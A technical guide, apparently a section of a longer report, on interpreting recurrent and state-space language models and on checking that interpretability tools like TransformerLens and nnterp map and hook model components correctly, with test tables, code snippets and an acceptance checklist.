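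Features found in recurrent models may be harder to interpret than those found in transformers. Nagaraj, Oruganti and Joshi (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens. Pythia had separate features for different formatting oddities, while Mamba combined unrelated oddities in what they call "junk drawer" neurons. They attribute this to the limited capacity of Mamba's state. But the two models also differ in size and training, so comparing one model from each family can't isolate the cause.

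*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained SAEs on the recurrent state. In Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention in Qwen3.5, each token writes a rank-one matrix to the state. Young gave the SAE's features the same shape so that one feature could replace one write. To test the features, Young replaced a write with the matching feature, let the model continue, and measured how far the output probabilities moved. For comparison, Young also deleted the write or inserted a random one.

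| Model | Learned feature did less damage than deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 92.4% of 4,851 cases |
| Mamba-2 370M | 88.1% of 2,500 cases |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48% of 600 cases |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 45.3% |

Doing better than deletion is a weak test. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the median divergence from the original output was 0.40 with the learned feature and 1.09 after deletion, so the features only partly replaced the writes. The 4B result is at chance even though that SAE reconstructed the state more accurately, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee usable features. The matching shape wasn't essential on Qwen3.5-0.8B, where a standard SAE, reduced to rank one afterwards, scored 91.4% in layer 9, compared with 91.3% for Young's. When Young retrained the SAE with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the individual features reappeared, so a single feature is weak evidence of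 a real component in the model.

Young also steered text generation by writing chosen directions into the state at three consecutive positions. For words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the word rose from 33% to 100%. These words made up a quarter of the 1,200 trials, and the edit never worked for the other three groups of words, so the overall share rose only from 8.3% to 25%. On Mamba-2, the same edit had no effect in 3,600 trials. Young believes this work is the first to steer a recurrent layer's cache, but Paulo and colleagues had already steered the states of Mamba and RWKV in 2024.

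### Whether effective attention describes the layer

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) extracted effective attention from Mamba-130M and compared it with the attention of Pythia-160M. The matrices looked similar, and in both models the links between distant tokens appeared in deeper layers. This similarity doesn't show that Mamba's matrix explains the model's predictions, because the matrix leaves out the convolution and the gate.

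In a transformer, a researcher can block the path from one token to another in a given head by setting their attention score to minus infinity. The equivalent in Mamba is to subtract the earlier token's term, as given by effective attention, from the recurrence's output at the later token. When Sharma and colleagues did this in Mamba-2.8B, the model could often still use the earlier token in copying and factual recall. The convolution had already mixed that token into the next three positions, so its information also reached the later token through their terms. The token's contribution to those terms is hard to remove because a nonlinear function follows the convolution.

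The circuit in the 370-million-parameter model points to the same problem. Since layer 39 stores each name one position late, an effective attention map there would show the final token attending to the comma after "Isaac", or to "went" after "Lauren". A researcher could easily conclude that the layer was tracking punctuation and verbs.

The gate also matters, though effective attention can't show its contribution. When Sharma and colleagues blocked that contribution at the subject's last token, patching the early layers restored much less of the correct answer.

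One reply is to include the missing parts in the matrix. For one channel, let $u$ be the input to the convolution at all positions, $K$ the matrix of convolution weights, $c$ the convolution's output and $g$ the gate after its SiLU function. Since $\text{SiLU}(c) = \sigma(c)\,c$, the gated output is $\tilde{M}u$, apart from the convolution's bias, with

$$\tilde{M} = \text{diag}(g)\,(M + D I)\,\text{diag}(\sigma(c))\,K$$

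If the convolution only copied the previous token, $K$ would move each column of $M$ back by one position, and the weight on the comma would return to "Isaac".

*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) takes this approach and covers most of the layer. One of its tests removes parts of an image, starting with those the explanation ranks as least important. If the ranking is right, the model should stay accurate for longer. With one standard way of combining layers, the new matrix scored 50.0, while the original effective attention and a vision transformer's attention both scored below 44. The new matrix was also better at separating objects from their background.

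These tests support using the fuller matrix to identify which inputs matter, but they don't show that changing one entry would isolate one path. The step size, the read and write vectors, the gate and $\sigma(c)$ all depend on the input, so a token influences the entries of $\tilde{M}$ as well as the values they multiply. Transformer attention weights also depend on the input, but within a head, the weight between two tokens is the only direct path between them. The fuller matrix would therefore reduce but not eliminate the leak that Sharma and colleagues found.

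Instead of blocking single pairs of tokens, they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which stops the layer from passing anything specific about that token to any later position. They tested this on 700 facts, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the tokens outside the subject in early and middle layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 50%. Blocking the subject did the most damage in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48, where the model seems to move the fact towards the end of the prompt. This resembles earlier findings on GPT models. But the method also affects every token in between, so it can't show that information passed directly from the subject to the last token.

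Young also tested the simplified effective attention for Gated DeltaNet, which leaves out the erase factor. Young used the decays and the later query to predict how a small change to the state would affect a later logit. At one head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the predictions had a median $R^2$ of 0.98 across eight features, where 1 is perfect. On Qwen3.5-4B the value was −0.05, slightly worse than always predicting the average. When Young wrote chosen directions into the state of the smaller model, the formula predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes were only weakly correlated (0.16).

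Young's derivation suggests that the simplified formula works best when later keys barely overlap with what is in the state. A researcher can check this overlap from the recorded keys before relying on the map. If later keys overlap with the state, or the convolution may have shifted the information, it is safer to use the map only to choose candidate tokens, then patch each candidate along with the few positions after it.

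## Checking the mapping and keeping it correct

A tool can load a new model, attach its hooks and generate fluent text while one of the hooks returns the wrong tensor. Every common check finds some of these errors and misses others, so a new model needs several:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Output parity | Errors in any computation the tool performs itself | Wrong names on a correct model, or a faulty reference |
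| Tensor shapes | A lost batch dimension, the wrong network, some wrong head counts | Confusion between tensors of the same shape |
| Attention weights sum to one | Scores recorded before the softmax | A wrong mask or rotation |
| An intervention changes the output | A hook on a copy that the model has finished using | An intervention in the wrong place |
| Skipping a layer preserves causality | Wrong layer order or numbering | Later tokens influencing earlier ones |
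| Generation over several passes | Faulty caches, and hooks that fire only on the prompt | Small numerical errors |

### Comparing outputs with a reference

The first check is whether the model's outputs match those of a reference implementation, usually the same model in Transformers, because later checks are hard to interpret if the model predicts wrongly. Both implementations should receive the same token IDs, since two tools may tokenize the same text differently. According to TransformerLens' *Contributing*, the tokenizer in Cohere's models adds a beginning-of-text token even though its settings turn that token off.

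Modular's *logit comparison* recommends comparing logits instead of generated tokens, because two models can pick the same token from different distributions. It describes three measures: mean absolute error, cosine distance and KL divergence. If a tool omits Cohere's factor of 1/16, all its logits are 16 times too large. Cosine distance is still zero, because it depends only on a vector's direction, but the other two measures reveal the error. If a tool adds 5 to every logit, the mean absolute error is 5 but the KL divergence is zero, because the probabilities haven't changed. TransformerLens uses the largest absolute difference, which also picks up an error in a single vocabulary entry.

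TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for adapter developers, recommends testing one token first, then 5 to 10, then longer prompts, because most adapter bugs appear with one token. But the softmax gives a lone token a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the queries, keys, rotation and mask can be wrong without changing the output. Models like gpt-oss are an exception, because a learned bias also enters the softmax. The guide's short parity script uses only a beginning-of-text token, so it can't detect these errors in most models. At least one test prompt should also be longer than the model's attention window.

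### Checking individual locations

When a tool runs the original model code, its outputs can match the original model's exactly even if a standard name refers to the wrong module. Shape tests catch some of these mistakes. They work best with dimensions of different sizes, such as 3 prompts of 7 tokens each, because swapping two dimensions of equal size doesn't change the shape.

For tensors of the same shape, a researcher can test whether the recorded parts add up. If $a_l$ and $f_l$ are the tensors that the tool records as the contributions of attention and the MLP in block $l$, a standard block should satisfy

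$$r_{l+1} - r_l = a_l + f_l$$

to within rounding. In Llama, the input to the second normalisation should also equal $r_l + a_l$. If a developer had swapped the paths for `ln1` and `ln2`, that input would be $r_l$ alone and the test would fail. In OLMo 2, the equation fails if the tool records the output of `self_attn` before its normalisation.

Attention weights should be non-negative and sum to one in each row, except with learned attention sinks or effective attention. A model in training mode can also fail this check, because dropout randomly removes some weights and enlarges the rest. Dumas notes that nnterp's attention hooks typically come after dropout. Calling `model.eval()` turns dropout off.

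Almost any edit to a model changes its output, so the intervention test only shows that the model uses the value the hook returns. Interventions with a known result are a stricter test. Returning an unchanged activation should leave the logits exactly the same. In a standard decoder, copying in the residual stream from a clean run at every position should restore the clean logits.

nnterp's `skip_layer` function passes a layer's input straight through as its output. Dumas lists a test that this preserves causality but doesn't describe it further. One version is to skip layer 5 and check that layers 0 to 4 produce the same outputs as before, that the output of layer 5 equals its input, and that the logits change. An off-by-one error in the layer numbers would fail the first or second part.

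A single forward pass also doesn't test the cache. To generate 20 tokens with a cache, the model runs 20 times, once on the prompt and then once for each new token except the last. A hook on a block should therefore fire 20 times, but TransformerLens' convolution hook in Mamba would fire only once. The reference has to use the same cache setting, since turning the cache on or off can change the output of some hybrid models.

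### How close is close enough

Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions matters. For example, the 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps only two or three significant digits and can't represent 257, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Eager attention and a fused kernel compute the same formula, but the kernel adds the terms in groups, so the results differ slightly even when both are correct.

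TransformerLens reports the differences it normally sees between the bridge and Transformers:

| Precision and attention | Normal largest difference |
|---|---|
| float32, eager | Below 0.00005 (0.0001 or more is suspicious) |
| float32, PyTorch's optimised attention | Below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager | Below 0.01 |

The bfloat16 limit of 0.01 is strict for large logits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range either match exactly or differ by at least 0.125. A wrapper can meet the limit because it runs the same code as the reference. An inference engine with its own kernels probably can't, so KL divergence is a fairer measure for it.

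Low precision can also hide bugs. The rotation bug in GLM-4.7-Flash changed the reconstructed attention by about 0.005, which would look like ordinary noise in bfloat16. TransformerLens therefore recommends float32 and eager attention on both sides for parity tests.

If a small difference remains, a developer can repeat the comparison in float64. Near 1, float32 numbers are $2^{-23}$ apart and float64 numbers are $2^{-52}$ apart, so rounding errors should shrink by a factor of about

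$$\frac{2^{-23}}{2^{-52}} = 2^{29} \approx 5 \times 10^8$$

A difference that stays the same size is a bug. The result may be less clear if the model's code forces some steps into float32, as Llama's eager attention does for the softmax.

The way a model is loaded can also change its outputs. Bakshi (2025), in *Logit Divergence Between Models Differently Converted to torch.bfloat16*, compared a model loaded directly in bfloat16 with the same model converted after loading. The two versions produced different intermediate and final outputs, and Bakshi didn't know why. One possible cause is that converting the whole model also rounds its rotary frequencies, which direct loading can leave in float32.

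Batching can also introduce differences. *Numerical Stability*, a page in the documentation for Bergson, a library that computes gradients for individual examples, attributes inconsistent gradients in batches to optimised attention. Bergson's diagnostic tests batches with and without padding, then recommends settings that fix the problem. Inconsistent gradients matter for attribution methods that use them, even if the model's logits pass a parity test.

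In a mixture-of-experts model, comparing the router's choices first helps separate out the tokens that rounding has sent to a different expert. TransformerLens also suggests leaving the weights unprocessed, which removes one source of rounding.

### Finding where two models diverge

When parity fails, the quickest approach is to compare activations in order and find the first location that differs. The TransformerLens guide lists common patterns, including these:

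| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Embeddings already differ | Missing embedding scale |
| Queries, keys and values match, but attention's output differs | Wrong number of key-value heads |
| Queries, keys and values are close, but logits differ everywhere | Wrong rotary base or scaling |
| Residual stream is off by a constant factor | Missing "one plus the weight" in RMSNorm |
| Normalisation differs by a tiny amount | Wrong value for $\epsilon$ |
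| Extreme logits are wrong | Missing logit cap |
| Outputs match only with raw weights | Error in weight processing |

For the last pattern, developers can turn on folding and centring one at a time until the difference appears.

The guide compares each block's output with the next entry in `hidden_states`. For the last block of GPT-2 or Llama, this gives a false alarm, because that entry has already been through the final normalisation.

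### What the tools' own tests cover

nnterp runs its tests whenever a user loads a model. They check the renamed modules, the shapes of layer outputs and, if the user has enabled them, the attention weights. For the weights, nnterp also checks that changing them changes the output. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that the model may transform attention weights again after the hook, and recommends printing the source code to see where the hook is. Users who set `allow_dispatch=False` to delay loading the weights also skip some of the tests.

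According to the nnterp documentation, an untested architecture that loads successfully is "probably working correctly". That is reasonable for module names and shapes. Outputs should match too, since nnterp runs the original code, but the tests would not catch a fault in the original code itself. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, not formal guarantees.

TransformerBridge has a longer suite called `verify_models`, which scores a model in phases:

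| Phase | What it tests | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forward pass against Transformers | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks and gradients with raw weights | 75% |
| 3 | The model after weight processing | 75% |
| 4 | Quality of generated text | None |
| 7 | Image input | 75% |
| 8 | Audio input | 75% |

Phases 5 and 6 of the underlying benchmark are optional tests of individual weight-processing settings and their combinations. In phases 2 and 3, the logits and loss must match regardless of the total score, but a model can pass even if some hook tests fail, so anyone who depends on a particular hook should check the detailed results.

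Phase 4 scores the model's generated text by its perplexity under GPT-2 Medium. A score below 50% adds a note but doesn't fail the model. The commit notes for GLM-4.7-Flash list a score of 69.3 for a tiny model with random weights. Random weights can't produce coherent text, so this phase could miss a serious fault. According to TransformerLens, a real bug can lower the score without failing the model.

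Some architectures skip part or all of the suite. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* omits the comparison with HookedTransformer in phases 2 and 3 for architectures whose hooks have different shapes. The two Mamba adapters have an empty list of phases, so `verify_models` skips them. State-space models lack the transformer-shaped hooks and weights that the phases assume, according to a comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* (2026). Separate integration tests verify the Mamba adapters, so a researcher who wants to know which Mamba hooks work has to read those tests.

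Large models often remain untested because the tests hold two copies of a model in memory at once. Phase 1 loads the reference and the bridge, and phases 2 and 3 load the bridge and HookedTransformer. A 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 GB in float32, so two copies need 56 GB. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models* module selects up to ten unverified models from each architecture, starting with the most downloaded. It doesn't repeat a successful test unless the user asks, so a "verified" result may predate the current release of Transformers.

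Lin reports that comparing interp-engine with Transformers and other interpretability engines revealed multiple incorrect outputs in the other engines, which the developers helped to fix. In the announcement, Lin doesn't identify the engines or the errors, say how closely outputs must match, or list any exempt hook points. Still, comparing several independent implementations can reveal a fault in the reference itself, which testing against Transformers alone can't. Lin plans to rerun the comparisons periodically.

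### When layers stopped returning tuples

When Transformers 4.54 switched the layers of Llama and Qwen from tuples to tensors, many old hooks kept running because Python accepts the index `[0]` on both. With four prompts of ten tokens and a width of 4,096, they produce the following:

| Expression in the hook | Tuple | Tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0]` | (4, 10, 4096), all prompts | (10, 4096), the first prompt |
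| `output[0][:, -1]` | (4, 4096), each prompt's last token | (10), one number for each token |
| `output[0][:, -1, :]` | (4, 4096), the same vectors | Error |
| `output[0].mean(0)` | (10, 4096), average over prompts | (4096), average over one prompt's tokens |
| `output[0].add_(v)` | Steers all four prompts | Steers only the first prompt |

The second and third expressions did the same thing before the change. On the new output, the version with the extra colon is safer because it causes an error when it indexes a third dimension that no longer exists.

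The steering mistake is the easiest to miss. In a batch of 32 prompts, the average effect would fall to about 1/32 of its true size, and a researcher might conclude that the model is hard to steer. A quick manual test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the old code still works with one prompt.

A safe hook handles both types and checks the number of dimensions:

```python
import torch

def get_hidden(output):
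    hidden = output if torch.is_tensor(output) else output[0]
    assert hidden.ndim == 3, hidden.shape
    return hidden

def set_hidden(output, hidden):
    return hidden if torch.is_tensor(output) else (hidden, *output[1:])

def steer(module, args, output):
    return set_hidden(output, get_hidden(output) + vector)
```

A model with several residual streams needs `ndim == 4`. The second function keeps the original return type because the next layer may fail if it receives a tuple instead of a tensor.

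nnterp's `layers_output` does the same job for reading and writing. Dumas reports that nnterp's load-time tests caught the change on the day of the release. A shape test is enough to find it, even with a single prompt, because the first dimension is missing.

### What changed in Transformers 5

Version 5 rearranges some weights as it loads them, so the architecture a tool infers from a model's files may not match the loaded model. Inspecting `model.named_parameters()` after loading is safer.

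For example, an older script might hook `mlp.experts.5`, which no longer exists in models with fused experts. The script stops with an error, so the researcher at least knows it needs changing.

Version 5 of the library collects `hidden_states` and attention weights by attaching its own forward hooks to the relevant modules, so the layers don't need to pass these values along in tuples. A researcher who adds a steering hook can then mistake the original activation for the steered one, or the reverse. PyTorch normally runs hooks in the order they were attached, and each one receives any changes made by earlier hooks. `hidden_states` therefore contains the steered activation if the steering hook was attached first, and the original if the library's hook was, even though the model continues with the steered version in both cases. Researchers can save the activation inside the steering hook to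 know which one they have.

The cache changes affect scripts that index a cache as nested tuples, as well as tools with their own generation loops, especially on hybrid models.

Version 5 also loads weights in their saved precision, whereas version 4 converted them to float32 by default. The same loading code can therefore produce a float32 model before an upgrade and a bfloat16 model afterwards, and the activations will differ even if nothing else has changed. Setting `dtype` explicitly prevents this.

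### How OpenELM lost its positions and its mask

Version 5 first creates a model without data, then fills it from the checkpoint. PyTorch models can have buffers, which are tensors that training doesn't change. The checkpoint leaves out non-persistent buffers because the model's code can compute them. According to TransformerLens, two such buffers in Apple's OpenELM models came out as zeros.

The first, `inv_freq`, holds the frequencies for rotary position encoding. If they are all zero, every rotation angle is zero, so the attention scores carry no information about distance.

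The second buffer is the causal mask. When it contains only zeros, it blocks nothing, so each token can attend to later ones. When both buffers contain only zeros, the order of the earlier words doesn't affect the model's prediction. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog", each followed by the same final token, would give the same prediction at that token.

According to TransformerLens, single forward passes appeared correct without the mask, but generation broke down immediately. However, the missing mask affects even a single pass if the input has more than one token. The last token has no later tokens to attend to, but the earlier ones do, and from the second layer onwards the last token attends to their altered activations.

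A parity test could miss this fault, because Transformers loads both the reference and the model inside the bridge. If neither copy has its buffers restored, their outputs match and both are wrong. If the tool repairs only its own copy, the test fails even though that copy is correct. Two tests that need no reference would catch the fault:

```python
def logits(x):
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(x).logits

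base = logits(tokens)

future = tokens.clone()
future[:, -1] = other_token
leak = (base[:, :-1] - logits(future)[:, :-1]).abs().max()

swapped = tokens.clone()
swapped[:, [1, 2]] = tokens[:, [2, 1]]
order = (base[:, -1] - logits(swapped)[:, -1]).abs().max()
```

Changing the last token shouldn't affect earlier positions, so `leak` should be zero or close to it. Swapping two different early tokens should change the prediction at the end, so `order` should be clearly above rounding noise. A model with only the rotary fault could still pass the second test, because the causal mask also gives it some information about order.

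Buffers that aren't in the checkpoint are easy to list:

```python
saved = model.state_dict().keys()
for name, buffer in model.named_buffers():
    if name not in saved:
        print(name, buffer.float().abs().max().item())
```

A maximum of zero isn't always an error, but it is worth comparing with the code that creates the buffer.

TransformerLens recomputes both OpenELM buffers after loading. It also prevents OpenELM's own code from replacing the loaded weights with random ones, which would otherwise happen in version 5. Other models need similar repairs. Baichuan's stored rotary values can contain garbage after loading. Some LLaVA-OneVision checkpoints have two conflicting settings for whether the output matrix reuses the embedding table, which leaves the output matrix with random values.

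### Keeping an adapter correct

An adapter that passes its checks today may fail after the next update. A project that always installs the latest version of Transformers, which had reached 5.15.1 by August 2026, can end up running different code partway through a study. Pinning the exact versions of Transformers, PyTorch and the interpretability tool prevents this. But a pinned environment can't load architectures added in later releases, so maintainers usually need a second environment to test new versions before they update the pinned ones.

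Hugging Face's own tests don't remove the need to check the mapping. *Writing model tests* describes a system that generates more than 100 tests for each model, covering saving and loading, generation, training and splitting a model across GPUs. A model can still pass such tests after its layers change their return type, because the library's own code handles the new type correctly.

The most useful regression test for an interpretability project is a small file of activations from a fixed prompt, saved from a version that passed all the checks. After each upgrade, a script can compare the new activations with the file:

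```python
reference = torch.load("reference.pt")
current = collect_activations(model, tokens)

for name, old in reference.items():
    new = current[name]
    assert new.shape == old.shape, name
    assert (new - old).abs().max() < 1e-4, name
```

`collect_activations` stands for the project's own caching code. This comparison also shows when a hook has started to return a different tensor, which a parity test that runs both sides on the new version does not. Large activations may need a relative tolerance.

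Tiny models make it practical to run tests for many architectures on every release. nnterp can test an architecture class with a toy model, and it warns users if it hasn't been tested with their versions of Transformers and NNsight. VeOmni's *Testing a New Model for Transformers v5* requires a toy configuration for each new model. Full-size models still need occasional tests. TransformerLens recommends verifying up to five of the smaller published models in a family, preferably with at most 7 billion parameters each, because errors can depend on size.

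A project's list of supported models can also contain errors. In TransformerLens, developers must now register an adapter in four places, and a test checks that three of them agree. The project records every test it has switched off and the condition for turning it back on. Before trusting a green test result, it is worth checking that the relevant test ran.

### Adapters drafted by AI

Larson announced in April 2026 that he was building a tool in which Claude drafts an adapter from a model's architecture ID on Hugging Face. The draft would give contributors a starting point, and Larson hopes to eventually automate the whole process. By September, the commit notes listed Claude as co-author of a batch of adapters.

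TransformerLens applies the same requirements to these adapters as to any others. Each needs a unit test for its unusual features and an integration test that compares its logits with those from Transformers. If no small model is available for the integration test, the developer has to say so in the proposed change. New adapters also go through the verification suite.

The commit notes give some evidence that this happens. They list the phase scores for the tiny GLM-4.7-Flash model and leave the full-size model marked as unverified. Breaking an adapter on purpose, as the developers did for FalconMamba, shows that its tests can fail. This is particularly useful when an AI has written both the adapter and the tests. The TransformerLens guide warns against tests that only confirm the values a developer put into them.

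These checks are best at catching numerical errors, because the reference outputs don't depend on who wrote the adapter. They are worse at catching names assigned to the wrong modules. An AI could assign `ln1` to a module with a different role and write a unit test that expects the same wrong path, and the model would still produce the right logits. A person should therefore compare the mapping with the model's source code. The addition test described earlier can confirm much of the mapping automatically.

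Human review can also catch problems in the output. The maintainer noticed repeated words in text generated with the proposed Gemma 4 adapters, even though the reported logits matched. No one has published a comparison of error rates in AI-drafted and human-written adapters, so it isn't clear whether AI drafts need more checking or just the same checks more often.

AWS has automated more of the checking. Its *Deep dive* describes an AI agent that tests models ported to Amazon's chips in eight stages, including structural analysis, tests of individual components, fault localisation and a final accuracy test. An agent like this can find the layer where a port diverges from the reference, but the reference still has to be correct.

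### Acceptance checklist

| Step | Accept if |
|---|---|
| Record the model revision, library versions, precision and attention implementation | Another person can recreate the setup |
| Compare the mapping with the printed module tree and the source code | Every name has the intended role in every type of layer |
| List the buffers that aren't in the checkpoint | The code explains any that contain only zeros |
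| Compare logits in float32 with eager attention, on one token, ten tokens and a prompt longer than the window | The largest difference is below 0.0001, or a float64 run shows that it is rounding |
| Change the last token, then swap two early ones | Earlier logits stay the same after the first change, and the final logits change after the second |
| Record activations for several prompts of equal length | Every tensor has the expected shape, including the batch dimension |
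| Add up the recorded contributions in each block | They equal the change in the residual stream, after any known scaling |
| Sum the attention weights in each row | Each sum is one, or the architecture explains the difference |
| Return an activation unchanged, then replace it with zeros | The logits stay the same the first time and change the second |
| Skip one layer | Earlier layers are unaffected and the skipped layer's output equals its input |
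| Generate 20 tokens with the cache on | Hooks fire on every pass, and the logits match a reference with the same cache setting |
| Break one part of the adapter on purpose | At least one test fails |
| Save the activations and repeat the tests before each upgrade | The new results match the saved ones |
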